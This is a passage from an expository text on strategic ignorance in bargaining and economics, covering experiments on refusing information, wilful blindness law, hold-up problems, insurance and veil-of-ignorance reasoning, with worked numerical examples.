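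Any two demands that add up to exactly 100 are then an equilibrium, including 99 and 1. Poulsen and Roos expected the players to settle on 50 each, because an even split is the obvious division for two people who can't consult each other. Schelling called such an outcome a focal point. B's refusal makes an even split possible but doesn't guarantee it. If local custom gave A 80% of such sums, both players might expect 80 and 20, and B would get only 20 by refusing to look.

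Like other commitments, the refusal works only if A knows about it before choosing a demand. If A doesn't know, B does at least as well by looking.

### Open and secret refusals in Copenhagen

Poulsen and Roos ran the game with 254 people at the University of Copenhagen. Participants kept the same role for 15 rounds and played each round with a randomly chosen partner. One group played a version in which B always saw A's demand. In the other three versions, B chose whether to see it.

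| When B chose, and what A knew | B players who refused to look |
|---|---|
| Before A's demand, and A knew the choice | 70.7% |
| Before A's demand, but A did not know the choice | 18.2% |
| After A's demand | 11.2% |

These figures are averages over all the rounds. When A could see B's choice, and refusing could therefore influence A, fewer than 40% of B players refused in the first round, but more than 85% did towards the end. When A couldn't see it, the share who refused settled at around 10%.

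Their earnings show why. The next table gives average demands and earnings in points.

| | A's demand | B's demand | A earned | B earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B openly refused to look | 49.6 | 50.2 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| B openly looked | 63.3 | 42.8 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| B had no choice and always saw the demand | 60.2 | 43.4 | 48.9 | 34.6 |
| B secretly refused to look | 59.9 | 49.0 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| B secretly looked | 59.9 | 43.6 | 46.6 | 33.7 |

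After an open refusal, nearly nine in ten players on each side demanded exactly 50. B players who openly refused earned about a third more than those who always saw the demand. Because they chose to refuse, they may have been better bargainers to begin with, but by the last rounds almost everyone was openly refusing.

A players lost very little when B openly refused to look at their demand. Most of B's gain came from avoiding breakdowns, which were common when B could see the demand. In those games, A players asked for about 60 points, far less than the 99 that theory predicts, but many B players still punished them by demanding more than was left. About 22% of B players did this when A demanded 65, and 70% did when A demanded 80. When B openly refused to look, A seldom made an insulting demand that B would have been tempted to reject.

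When refusals were secret, A went on demanding about 60 while B asked for about 49, so their demands often added up to more than 100 and neither player got anything.

B therefore has to judge how likely A is to notice the refusal. Suppose A will demand 50 if he notices it and 60 if he doesn't. By looking, B can get at least 40. By refusing and demanding 50, B gets 50 if A has noticed and nothing otherwise, so refusing is better only if the chance that A notices is above 80%. This threshold is lower if A would otherwise demand more. If he would demand 90, B can be sure of only 10 by looking, so refusing is better if the chance is above 20%.

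### Learning to refuse

Most B players needed practice before they openly refused to look. The share who refused grew by about 3.5 percentage points a round, and players who had earned well by refusing were more likely to refuse again. *Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen 2007), an earlier version of the study, attributes the slow start to a bias towards thinking that information is good. The A players' demands, however, showed no trend over the 15 rounds, which suggests that they understood what a refusal meant as soon as they met one.

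People may learn more slowly in complicated games. Poulsen and Roos compare their results with an experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann on a Cournot duopoly, in which each firm does better by moving early than by waiting to see the other's output. Many participants waited anyway, and the number who did so fell only slowly. They had to work out how both firms' output affected profits to see why waiting was a mistake. A negotiator who faces a problem once, without the 15 rounds of practice, may well make the same mistake.

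Outside a laboratory, the other side can also try to get around the refusal. A seller whose customer won't open her letter can say the price aloud, print it on the envelope or send it to his colleague. Once the customer knows the price, his promise not to look no longer helps him. He could protect himself by giving his own sealed offer to a third party before the letter arrives, with instructions that nobody may change it. Reading the letter would then make no difference, even if the seller knew he had read it.

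### Making an offer without knowing its effect

People often reject unfair offers, but they may be more forgiving of a proposer who didn't know the offer was unfair. If so, a proposer could gain by refusing to learn what an offer does to the other side. This wouldn't help if responders cared only about money, because they would accept any offer better than nothing, whatever the proposer knew.

Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*, tested this with 592 people in Cologne, each of whom played once. A proposer offers one of two options, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Option A always pays the proposer €6, and option B always pays somewhat less. A random draw determines the responder's payoffs. Half the time, A is better for both players. The other half, their interests conflict because A gives the responder only €1, while B divides the money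 almost equally.

The responder always knew which situation they were in. In two versions of the experiment, the experimenters decided whether the proposer knew too. In three others, the proposer could find out for free or stay ignorant. The table shows how many responders were willing to accept the €1 offer.

| Version | Proposer knew | Proposer did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenters decided whether he knew | 69% (11 of 16) | 94% (15 of 16) |
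| Proposer decided, and the responder learned what he knew | 40% (14 of 35) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| As above, but attempts to find out failed half of the time | 40% (8 of 20) | 68% (21 of 31) |

In every version, responders were more willing to accept the offer from an uninformed proposer. But the groups were small, and the difference in the second row could easily be chance. The other two differences are only marginally significant. Asking the same responders about both cases gives better evidence. Of the 35 who faced an informed proposer, 14 accepted the €1 offer, but 21 said they would have accepted it from a proposer who had chosen to stay ignorant. That difference is statistically significant, although it relies partly on hypothetical answers.

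### Why responders forgive ignorance

The pattern fits the idea that responders punish unfair intentions as well as unfair results. A responder who rejects a €1 offer gives up €1 to take €6 away from the proposer. Responders accepted least often, 40% of the time, when the proposer had chosen to find out that the offer was unfair and made it anyway. When the experimenters had told him it was unfair, 69% accepted, and almost everyone accepted when he had no way of knowing.

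Doubt about whether the proposer had chosen to stay ignorant also seems to have helped him. When attempts to find out could fail, a responder who met an ignorant proposer couldn't tell whether he had tried. 68% of these responders accepted, ten percentage points more than when the proposer's ignorance was certainly deliberate, although a gap of that size could be chance in groups this small. *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* (Huang, Kessler and Niederle, 2025) reports a related experiment in which fairness also affected bargaining less when the players had less information.

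Some proposers anticipated this leniency. When the responder would learn whether they had looked, 24% stayed ignorant, compared with 12% when this was hidden. The hidden version had few participants, so the exact difference is uncertain. In the open version, 19 of the 23 proposers who stayed ignorant expected responders to accept a €1 offer from an ignorant proposer, compared with 26 of the 72 who looked. One proposer who stayed ignorant said he wanted an excuse for the unfair offer.

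Staying ignorant seems to have helped only proposers who meant to choose option A anyway. When interests conflicted, option A was worth €3.50 on average to a proposer who hadn't looked (€6 with a 58% chance of acceptance), compared with €2.40 to one who had. But a proposer who looked could instead choose the nearly equal option, which was probably worth more than €3.50. Responders in the first two versions always accepted it, and Conrads and Irlenbusch describe it as only slightly worse for the proposer than option A.

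Most proposers who looked chose to be fair. In the open version, only 3 of the 35 who learned that interests conflicted made the €1 offer. Of those who stayed ignorant, 12 out of 23 said they would have made it even if they had known that interests conflicted. Responders therefore have some reason to suspect the motives of a deliberately ignorant proposer, although responders in the experiment gave such proposers the benefit of the doubt.

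### Ignorance that weakens a bargainer

Not knowing the other side's payoffs is different from not knowing how much there is to divide. Conrads and Irlenbusch cite an experiment by Roth and Murnighan in which negotiators made lower offers to people who didn't know how much money was at stake. Such people can't tell a stingy offer from a generous one, and the other side takes advantage. In an older experiment by Siegel and Fouraker, buyers knew both sides' payoffs while sellers knew only their own. The sellers tended to do better, perhaps because they had no reason to lower their expectations, but the difference was not significant.

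The option to look can also make the other side demand more. In an experiment by Poulsen and Tan, which Conrads and Irlenbusch describe, responders named the smallest offer they would accept, and some proposers could look at this figure before making an offer. Responders named higher minimums when proposers could look. About a third of the proposers who could look chose not to and offered half.

A responder might also avoid finding out how unequal an offer is. *Deliberately Ignoring Inequality to Avoid Rejecting Unfair Offers* discusses people who do this so that they won't feel provoked into a costly rejection. Not knowing saves them money once the offer has been made. But a proposer who knew beforehand that the responder wouldn't check could safely offer less, so responders do better to keep this kind of ignorance secret.

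### Refusing to learn which game it is

In the experiments so far, a player declines to learn one fact about a single game. In *Strategic commitment to forgo information* (Kandel, Mugerman and Winter, 2025), each pair of players saw two games, and each player chose, at no cost, whether to find out which one they were playing. Before they played, each was told whether the other had chosen to find out. The players had common interests in one set of games and conflicting interests in another, and a third set contained one game of each kind.

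An example with invented payoffs shows how ignorance can help in a mixed set of games. The set contains two equally likely games. One is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. In the other, each player does better by cooperating, again whatever the other does.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Common interests | Average |
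|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 5, 5 | 7, 7 | 6, 6 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 0, 6 | 4, 5 | 2, 5.5 |
| Both defect | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

If both players look, they defect in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperate in the other game, so each averages (3 + 7)/2 = 5. If neither looks, they can't choose to defect in just the prisoner's dilemma, so only the last column matters. A player who expects the other to cooperate gets 6 by cooperating and 5.5 by defecting, so both can cooperate and get 6.

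If only the first player looks, the second knows that she will defect in the prisoner's dilemma. He would average 3.5 by cooperating and 4 by defecting, so he defects. She then gets 3 in the prisoner's dilemma and 4 in the other game, an average of 3.5. If she had not looked, he would have cooperated and she would have got 6.

In this example, whether a player does better by refusing to look depends on how likely her partner is to refuse. If he looks, she gets 4 by refusing and 5 by looking too. If r is the chance that he refuses, she expects 4 + 2r by refusing and 5 − 1.5r by looking, so refusing is better if r is above 2/7, or about 29%. She also has to trust him to cooperate afterwards, because two players who haven't looked could both defect and get only 3.

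Kandel and colleagues found that their participants recognised that giving up information could lead the other player to cooperate more, and that the pattern of refusals matched what theory predicts for rational players. These results are more favourable than the slow learning in Copenhagen and cover several games instead of one, so they strengthen the case that people can recognise harmful information when someone sets out the choice clearly. As in the open version of the Copenhagen game, the experimenters made sure that the other player would know about a refusal, which negotiators usually have to arrange themselves.

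### Ignorance as an excuse

Some people avoid information even when nobody can respond. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025), a review of later work, describes an experiment that Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published in 2007. Each participant chose between $6 and $5 for himself. His choice also gave another person either $1 or $5, but he didn't know which option was better for that person unless he clicked a button. Clicking was free, and the other person had no say. Even so, 44% chose without clicking.

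Later experiments have mostly confirmed the result. In 14 studies of the same game collected by Grossman and Hua, 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45%) stayed ignorant, though the share ranged from 16% to 73% between studies. *Ignorance by choice*, a larger analysis by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, covers 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in this game and variations on it. Vu reports that about 40% avoided the information, and that 39% of choices were altruistic when people could avoid it, compared with 55% when they had to know.

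The recipient can't change anything in response, so this ignorance is not a bargaining move. People may stay ignorant so they can take the $6 and still think of themselves as fair. Grossman and Hua note that participants readily overcome a default of ignorance when it would no longer give them an excuse for being selfish, which supports this view.

Self-image is only part of the explanation. Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, compared the usual game with versions that removed any threat to the participants' image. Among 6,421 people, image concerns increased avoidance, but much less than one might have expected. Many people may just not pay attention. In one of Grossman's experiments, far fewer people stayed ignorant if they had to actively choose ignorance, and fewer still if they would see the information unless they declined it.

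How a person came to be ignorant can therefore help show whether the ignorance is deliberate. A manager who hasn't opened a report may want to be able to say he didn't know, or may have 200 unread messages. Inattention is much less likely if he has told his staff to stop sending such reports.

### Punishing the refusal or forcing the facts on someone

Others can make ignorance less attractive by punishing it. In *Does Willful Ignorance Deflect Punishment?*, Bartling, Engl and Weber (2013) added to the game an observer who could punish the person making the choice. When the result was unfair, observers punished people who had stayed ignorant less than people who had looked and chosen the same option, but when the result was not unfair, they punished the ignorant more. So they treated deliberate ignorance as a fault in itself, but a smaller one than knowingly causing harm.

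That leaves a selfish person with a reason not to look. To remove it, observers would have to punish an unfair choice made in deliberate ignorance at least as heavily as the same choice made knowingly. In the Cologne experiment, responders could have done this by rejecting €1 offers from the deliberately ignorant as often as from the informed. But each rejection would have cost them €1, and they had little to gain from deterring a proposer they met only once. A firm that deals with many suppliers can expect to earn back what it loses by rejecting such offers, because it gains a reputation for rejecting them.

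Another reply is to force the information on the person who avoided it. In *Unwillingly Informed*, Grossman, Hua and colleagues (2025) gave a third party the power to tell participants what their choice would do to the recipient. Almost half of the participants tried to avoid the information and received it anyway. They often changed their choice to help the recipient, even though it cost them money.

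In *Strategic Ignorance in the Presence of Bystanders*, their registration of the same study, Grossman and colleagues report that knowing the informer might tell them had no effect on how many participants sought the information. But the share who stayed ignorant fell by more than half when participants decided whether to look on one screen and chose the payments on another.

Most participants who could reward an informer did so, but those who had received unwelcome news were more likely to withhold the reward. People who can choose their informers can avoid unwelcome news altogether. Grossman and Hua describe an experiment in which participants chose advisers in a competitive market. Those who didn't want to know chose advisers who kept quiet, and the presence of informed advisers made little difference to how much people knew or gave. A disclosure rule is therefore more likely to work if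 the recipient can't choose or pay the informer.

### Wilful blindness

The law can also treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Many offences require that the defendant knew some fact, which gives people a reason not to find out. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, a court may convict a courier of knowingly carrying drugs if he was nearly sure what was in a suitcase and took care not to open it.

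The US Supreme Court set out a test for this in a patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). The French company SEB held an American patent on a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, bought one of SEB's fryers in Hong Kong, where it carried no American patent markings, and copied everything but its cosmetic features. It hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any American patents, but didn't tell him that it had copied SEB's fryer. He failed to find SEB's patent and gave a favourable opinion. Pentalpha then supplied the fryers to companies that sold them in the United States.

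SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe its patent. The Court held that inducement requires knowledge that the sales infringe a patent. It also held that wilful blindness counts as knowledge if the defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning it. The Court upheld the verdict against Pentalpha by eight votes to one. It could see no reason for Pentalpha to keep the lawyer uninformed except to deny knowledge later.

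The lawyer's opinion would have been useful to Pentalpha because his ignorance was real. Sending an uninformed representative is a good way to make ignorance convincing, but the doctrine applies to the person who kept the representative uninformed rather than the representative.

The two conditions make the test narrower than a rule against carelessness. The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha deliberately disregarded a known risk that SEB had a patent. The Supreme Court considered that too weak, because a person can know of a risk without being nearly certain, and can ignore it without doing anything to avoid learning the truth. A participant in Dana's experiment might well meet neither condition. He knows only that his interests have an even chance of conflicting with the other person's, and he stays ignorant just by not clicking.

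A stricter rule would reject more excuses, but it would also catch people who were merely busy and push everyone to investigate matters that are probably innocent. One compromise is to impose a duty to inquire in particular situations. For example, a bank that must check its customers' identities can't defend itself by saying it never asked.

Treating people as if they knew what they avoided learning works when not knowing would otherwise reduce their blame or liability. Similarly, a contract can provide that a notice takes effect on delivery, even if nobody opens it, so a tenant can't delay an eviction by leaving the landlord's letter sealed. This approach does much less against a bargainer who refuses to read a demand. In the Copenhagen game, declaring that B had read A's demand would not have told B the number, so B would still have asked for 50 and A would still have had to leave B that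 amount.

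## Staying uninformed so that others will invest, work or trade

A negotiator who refuses to read a demand is protecting herself, but people can also stay uninformed to reassure someone else. A seller who can't find out how much a customer values his goods can't set a price that takes all of that value, so the customer has more reason to invest in making better use of the goods.

### A buyer who won't invest

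Suppose a factory needs a part that only one firm makes. The part costs nothing to produce and is worth 5 to the factory. The factory could raise the part's value to 10 by spending 3 on new machinery. The seller then names a price, which the factory can accept or reject.

If the seller sees the machinery, he raises his price from 5 to 10. The factory would then have spent 3 and gained nothing, so it doesn't invest, and a possible gain of 2 is lost. Economists call it hold-up when one party takes the gains from another's investment after it can no longer be withdrawn.

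If the seller can't see the machinery, he has to guess, and no certain outcome is stable. If he were sure that the buyer had invested, he would charge 10, and the buyer would regret investing. If he were sure that she hadn't, he would charge 5, and she could gain 5 by spending 3. In equilibrium, both therefore choose at random:

- The seller earns 5 for certain by charging 5. Charging 10 earns him 10 if the buyer has invested and nothing otherwise. These are equally good for him if she invests half of the time.
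- The buyer gains 5 from her investment if the price is 5 and nothing if it is 10. This covers her cost of 3 if the seller charges 5 in 60% of cases.

If the seller can't see whether the buyer has invested, the buyer invests half of the time, but neither ends up better off on average. The investments add an average of 1 to the total (half of 2). An equal loss cancels this gain, because in 20% of cases the seller asks 10 from a buyer who hasn't invested and loses a sale worth 5. The buyer still averages 0 and the seller 5.

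Krähmer (2024), in *The hold-up problem with flexible unobservable investments*, shows that the buyer gains if each increase in her chance of success costs more than the last. Suppose a chance f of raising the value from 5 to 10 costs her 3f + 2f². Even if she is sure the price will be 5, her best choice is f = ½. The seller then has no reason to charge more than 5, so no sale fails and the buyer averages 0.5. The rising cost helps her because the seller can be confident that she hasn't secretly invested more.

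### How much the seller should know

Sales fail in the first example because the seller can make only one offer. *Unobservable Investment and the Hold-Up Problem* (Gul 2001) proved that if the seller makes all the offers and can make them in quick succession, the buyer invests efficiently and the seller takes all the surplus. In the example, the seller would get 7, which is the value of 10 minus the buyer's cost. His ignorance would earn him 2 and earn the buyer nothing.

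*Information and bargaining in the hold‐up problem* (Lau, 2008) finds that partial ignorance is best with a single offer. Suppose the seller has just under a 40% chance of finding out whether the buyer has invested. The buyer still invests half of the time, but when the seller is uninformed he now almost always charges 5, so hardly any sales fail. The total rises from 5 to nearly 6, and the seller gets the increase. If his chance of finding out were above 40%, the buyer would stop investing. With repeated offers, Lau found that complete ignorance is best.

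It also matters whether the seller sees the investment itself or its result. Suppose the buyer spends 1.5 for a 50% chance of raising the value to 10, and the seller sees the spending but not whether it worked. He still can't do better than charging 5, so she averages 2.5 − 1.5 = 1. She would like to show him that she has invested this much and no more. *Information and the hold‐up problem* (Hermalin and Katz, 2009) gives conditions under which letting the seller see the investment lowers his earnings and raises the buyer's, while reducing investment and total surplus. Under other conditions, it raises both investment and total surplus.

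These results suggest that organisations could encourage investment by controlling information instead of bargaining power. *Price-setting power vs. private information* (Sloof, 2008) traces the idea to several economists, including William Rogerson in 1992. It also quotes Gul's suggestion that audits, disclosure rules and privacy rights could serve this purpose.

### Hidden investment in the laboratory

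In practice, people exploit each other less than the theory assumes. *Experiments on the hold-up problem and delegation* (Yang, 2021) surveys 26 experimental studies and reports that all found some underinvestment, but less than self-interest would predict. Many investors count on the other side to be fair, and hiding the investment may undermine this because the other side can't see the generous act it would otherwise reward.

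Sloof, Oosterbeek and Sonnemans (2007), in *Does making specific investments unobservable boost investment incentives?*, tested this over 36 rounds, varying the cost of investing and whether the other player could see the investment. When the other player could see it, he divided the proceeds as he liked, so a selfish investor had no reason to invest. Hiding the investment increased it when investing was expensive but made no difference when it was cheap.

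The factory example suggests why cost matters. If a fair-minded seller split the gain of 5 equally, the buyer would get 2.5. That would cover a cost of 2, so she could invest openly and rely on his fairness. It would not cover a cost of 3, so she would then have more to gain from secrecy.

Sloof's own experiment, with 160 students in Amsterdam, gave less encouraging results. The seller's private information was what his other customers would pay him, which was either 4,000 or nothing, with equal chances. An investment of I cost I² and raised the good's value to the buyer from 4,000 to 4,000 + 100I. A buyer who sets the price without knowing the seller's alternative can offer 0 and fail to get the good half of the time, or offer 4,000 and always get it. The higher offer is worthwhile for her only if I is at least 40. A selfish seller should therefore invest 40 when the buyer doesn't know his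 alternative, and nothing when she does. When the buyer invests instead, she should invest 25 if she doesn't know the alternative and 50 if she does.

Neither change appeared. Private information had no effect on investment, although people invested more when they could set the price. Sloof thinks a dislike of unequal outcomes roughly explains the results. Staying uninformed may therefore not increase investment if investors already trust the uninformed person to be fair.

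In a long relationship, secrecy can also hurt the investor. *Investing in a Relationship* finds that hiding the returns helps her keep them but makes it harder to use the investment to motivate the other party.

### A customer who can't accept excuses

Ignorance can also make a threat credible. Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, showed that a principal (someone who hires another person to do a job) may get less effort when it becomes easier to find out how that person has performed, because a better-informed principal finds it harder to carry out her threats.

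Suppose a firm hires a supplier for a year and then decides whether to renew his contract for a second and final year. Half of all suppliers are able, and each supplier knows whether he is able. An able supplier delivers on time 90% of the time if he works hard and 50% if he doesn't. The others are always late. Hard work costs an able supplier 3, and renewal is worth 10 to him.

If the firm can't find out why a delivery was late, it replaces the supplier, because only one late supplier in eleven is able. An able supplier therefore works hard, since this raises his chance of renewal by 40 percentage points, which is worth 4 to him. But if the firm can easily discover that a late supplier is able, it will keep him, because a replacement has only an even chance of being as good, so he can slack. If an on-time delivery is worth 20 to the firm, his slacking costs it 8 in the first year.

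When the excuse is true, the firm's ignorance hurts both sides. An able supplier who works hard is still late 10% of the time through bad luck, and he then loses a contract worth 10 to him. The firm loses 5, because in the final year, with no renewal to work for, an able supplier is worth 10 to it and an unknown replacement only 5. Since this happens 10% of the time, the firm's average loss is 0.5, far less than the 8 it gains from his effort.

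The policy fails if luck matters more. If hard work raised the chance of an on-time delivery only from 50% to 70%, it would be worth 2 to the supplier, less than its cost. He wouldn't work hard, and the firm would still dismiss able suppliers half the time, for no benefit.

The facts have to be hard for the firm to get. If it only announces that it will accept no excuses, a supplier with photographs of a flooded warehouse can still send them, and the firm would then want to keep him. Limited access to the facts may be one advantage of buying from an independent company, whose workshop the customer can't inspect, over making the same thing in-house. Crémer (2009), in *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard*, found that cutting the flow of information can also give people more incentive to reveal what they know.

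### Selling a car without knowing its quality

Ignorant sellers could revive Akerlof's used-car market, as Wheeler suggests. Suppose half of all cars are good. A good car is worth $8,000 to its owner and $10,000 to a buyer, while a bad one is worth $2,000 to its owner and $4,000 to a buyer.

The average car is worth $7,000 to a buyer, but an owner who knows that hers is good won't sell for that, because it is worth $8,000 to her. Buyers realise that only bad cars are for sale and pay $4,000. An informed owner therefore ends up with either a car worth $8,000 or a payment of $4,000, an average of $6,000. Someone who has just inherited a car and knows nothing about its quality values it at $5,000, its average value to an owner. Buyers who know that she is uninformed will pay her $7,000.

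She would do even better by having a mechanic inspect the car in secret. She could then keep it if it was good and sell it for $7,000 if it was bad, for an average of $7,500. Buyers therefore have to consider whether she has done this. If they think the chance is 50%, they will expect two of every three cars that such sellers offer to be bad, and the price will fall to $6,000. A seller who really hasn't had her car inspected then gets no more than she would have averaged if everyone had known that she was informed.

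A seller who can prove her car's quality also gains little by staying ignorant of it. If a trustworthy inspection cost nothing, she would get $10,000 for a good car and $4,000 for a bad one, which also averages $7,000, and the buyer would know what he was getting.

### Genetic tests and insurance

Someone buying insurance can lose by learning about her own health if the insurer is allowed to ask what she knows. Suppose a woman has a 10% chance of carrying a dangerous gene variant. Over ten years, 22% of carriers die, compared with 2% of other people. If the insurer charges just enough to cover its expected costs, $100,000 of ten-year life insurance costs her $4,000 before a test, $2,000 after a negative result and $22,000 after a positive one.

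The average price is the same with or without the test. But by taking it first, she risks a bill she may not be able to pay, in which case she goes without cover. She would do better to buy the policy and then take the test, unless the result is medically urgent. If it could lead to treatment that would save her life, avoiding it to keep her premium down would be a poor bargain. (If everyone's results became public before anybody had bought cover, nobody could insure against being a carrier.)

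The law can remove some of this incentive to stay ignorant. In the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers from using genetic results to set premiums, but it does not apply to life insurance. A ban also lets people who know they are at high risk buy extra cover at the ordinary price, which raises the price for everyone else.

### Why a buyer may want to know only part of the truth

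Even a buyer who has nothing to invest can do better by not knowing exactly how much she would value a product. In 2017 the economists Anne-Katrin Roesler and Balázs Szentes worked out what a buyer should learn when a monopolist knows how well informed she is and sets his price accordingly.

Suppose a product's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and it costs the seller nothing to make. The table shows average payoffs.

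| What the buyer learns | Price | Chance of a sale | Buyer gets | Seller gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50 | 100% | $0 | $50 |
| Only whether the value is above $62 | $31 | 100% | $19 | $31 |
| The best partial information | About $20 | 100% | About $30 | About $20 |
| The exact value | $50 | 50% | $12.50 | $25 |

If a buyer learns nothing about how much the product is worth to her, the seller can charge her the average value, $50. If she learns the exact value, he still charges $50 but sells only to the half of buyers who value the product at more than that.

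The arrangement in the second row works because the seller has only two sensible prices. A buyer who learns that the value is below $62 expects it to be $31, and one who learns that it is above $62 expects $81. At $81 he would sell 38% of the time and earn slightly less than $31 on average, so he charges $31 and always makes a sale. Both do better than when the buyer knows the exact value.

The partial information that is best for the buyer divides the possible values more finely. The seller then earns about the same from any price between $20 and $87, so he is willing to charge $20. He earns less than he would if the buyer knew everything, and her payoff is more than twice as high.

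The buyer in the second row pays $31 for something that is worth less than that 31% of the time. Once the seller had set the price, she could raise her average gain from $19 to about $24 by learning the exact value and refusing those purchases. But if the seller expected her to do this, he would charge $50. Krähmer notes a result by Ravid and colleagues that buyers who gather information in secret end up worse off when it costs very little than when it is free.

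### Deciding whether to stay uninformed

Anyone considering this kind of ignorance should first ask who would exploit the information. Suppose an online marketplace can see which of its sellers' products sell best, and sellers hold back new ideas because they expect it to copy them. The threat comes from the department that designs the marketplace's own products. Keeping the sales figures from the chief executive would achieve nothing if that department still had them. Fraud investigators could perhaps keep using them safely.

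The sellers must also be able to tell that the marketplace lacks the information. A promise not to look is weak evidence, because copying a successful product would be just as profitable after the promise. Letting sellers handle their own payments would be more convincing, because the marketplace would never receive their sales figures.

Finally, the marketplace has to compare the gain with the cost of making worse decisions. Suppose new products would bring in 50 a year in fees if every seller believed that the marketplace was staying uninformed, but that without the figures it would lose 20 a year to fraud it could no longer detect. If the fees rise in proportion to the share of sellers who believe this, staying uninformed is worthwhile only if that share is above 40%. The marketplace might avoid most of the loss and keep sellers' trust by checking the figures for fraud and then deleting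 them, but only if it could prove that it had kept no copy.

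## Agreeing before anyone knows their position

A seller who can't see how much a customer has invested lacks information that the customer has. Ignorance can also help when it is shared, as when neither of two rivals knows which of them will win. Each may then accept a division as insurance against losing, although the eventual winner would have refused it had they known the outcome.

Suppose a prize of 100 will go entirely to A or B, and each values an amount x at √x. Each extra unit is then worth less than the one before, so both dislike risk. With even odds and no agreement, each has a 50% chance of getting a value of √100 = 10 and a 50% chance of getting nothing, which averages 5. If they agree beforehand to split the prize equally, each is sure of √50, or about 7.07.

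They can also gain from an agreement when the odds are uneven. If A's chance of winning is p, A expects 10p without an agreement and accepts any share of at least 100p². B expects 10(1 − p) and accepts any split that leaves B at least 100(1 − p)². Both therefore accept any share for A between 100p² and 100(1 − (1 − p)²).

| A's chance of winning | Shares for A that both accept | Width of the range |
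|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 to 75 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 64 to 96 | 32 |
| 0.95 | 90.25 to 99.75 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 100 only | 0 |

The range of figures both would accept is 200p(1 − p) wide, so it narrows as the winner becomes clearer and disappears when the winner is certain. A and B still have to settle on a figure within the range. At even odds an equal split is the obvious choice, but when p is 0.8 no figure stands out.

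A and B gain from agreeing only because they dislike risk. If each valued money in proportion to its amount, A would demand at least 100p and B would leave A no more than 100p, so neither would gain from an agreement. Large firms or governments that can absorb a loss may therefore have little to gain by agreeing.

### Real and imagined ignorance

Economists and philosophers have used this kind of ignorance to work out what is just and to explain how people with opposed interests come to agree. Suppose two people have to choose between two rules. The first rule gives each of them 50. The second is more productive but gives one person 160 and the other 40.

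The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1953 that a person judges impartially if she chooses as though she had an equal chance of being anyone affected. With the square-root values, the unequal rule gives her an average of 9.49 and the equal rule 7.07, so she chooses the unequal one.

The philosopher John Rawls reached a different answer in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, their talents or even their values, and with no basis for estimating the odds. He argued that they would protect whoever ended up worst off. In this case, his reasoning favours the equal rule, because the worst-off person gets 50 under it instead of 40.

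In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock wrote about real rather than imagined ignorance. People who choose a constitution can't foresee which side of each future dispute they will be on, so even selfish people may agree unanimously. In the example, both accept the unequal rule if they think the odds are even. But someone who puts his chance of getting the 160 below about 12% expects to do better under the equal rule, so he refuses.

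Harsanyi and Rawls make claims about justice and ask him to set aside what he knows about his prospects, so his refusal is no objection to them. Buchanan and Tullock's argument is mainly about getting agreement, and it fails if people can already predict where they will end up. Anyone trying to get rivals to sign an agreement needs them to be truly uncertain, because a likely winner can imagine losing and still refuse.

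### Experiments on impartial reasoning

Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman tested the imagined kind of ignorance in seven experiments with 6,261 people, published in 2019. Some participants first considered what they would want if they didn't know which of the affected people they would be. They then answered an ordinary version of the same question, such as a medical dilemma or a real choice between a more and a less effective charity. They chose the option that did the most good overall more often than participants who hadn't done the exercise.

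Laura Weidinger and colleagues published five studies with 2,508 people in 2023. In one task, members of a group gathered wood, some from fields dense with trees and others from sparse ones. Participants chose whether an AI assistant would maximise the group's total harvest or give priority to the worst-off members. Those who did not yet know their own position were more likely to choose priority for the worst off.

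People favoured the greatest total benefit in one set of results and the worst off in the other, but they were answering different questions. Someone who is equally likely to be any of several patients improves her own chance of survival by saving more of them. In the wood-gathering task, the principle that raised the total also gave most of the help to people who were already doing well. Not knowing their position makes people less partial to themselves, but it doesn't determine which rule they will think fair.

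Weidinger and colleagues also let participants reconsider once they knew their position. Those who had chosen without knowing it were more likely to keep their choice, even when they could gain by changing it. This is encouraging for anyone who worries about broken agreements, but the participants had little at stake and weren't bargaining with a rival who could refuse a deal.

### News that arrives too early

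Suppose somebody announces the winner of the prize before A and B have signed an agreement to share it. The winner then has no reason to share, so one gets 100 and the other gets nothing. Before either knows who won, the prospect of such an announcement lowers each one's expected utility from 7.07 to 5. Each would accept a certain 25 instead of an even chance of the prize, so together they would give up as much as half the prize to keep the result secret until they had signed.

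In *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), Hirshleifer found this effect in a market where people own claims to corn that pay out in different weather. While nobody knows the weather, they can trade claims to protect themselves. If a forecast comes out first, claims on the wrong weather become worthless and their owners have nothing to trade. He concluded that risk-averse people would pay an informed outsider to keep quiet until they had traded.

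By contrast, a trader who has private news of the coming weather can profit by selling claims that will be worthless and buying valuable ones before prices change. In Hirshleifer's basic market, where people can trade but not produce, her gain comes entirely from other traders. Each trader therefore has a reason to seek a forecast that would leave them all worse off if it became public before they traded.

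Early news can be useful if it helps people produce more. In the prize example, suppose that knowing the winner in advance would let the parties enlarge the prize. If the winner were announced before they signed, the prize would have to double to 200 to give each party the same expected utility (half of √200) as an equal split of 100 (√50).

A and B can get both benefits by signing before they hear the news, since Hirshleifer found that news does no such harm once people have made their trades. If the news raised the prize to 150, they would get √75 = 8.66 each by signing first, but would average only 6.12 if they heard the news first.

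### Parties who suspect their position

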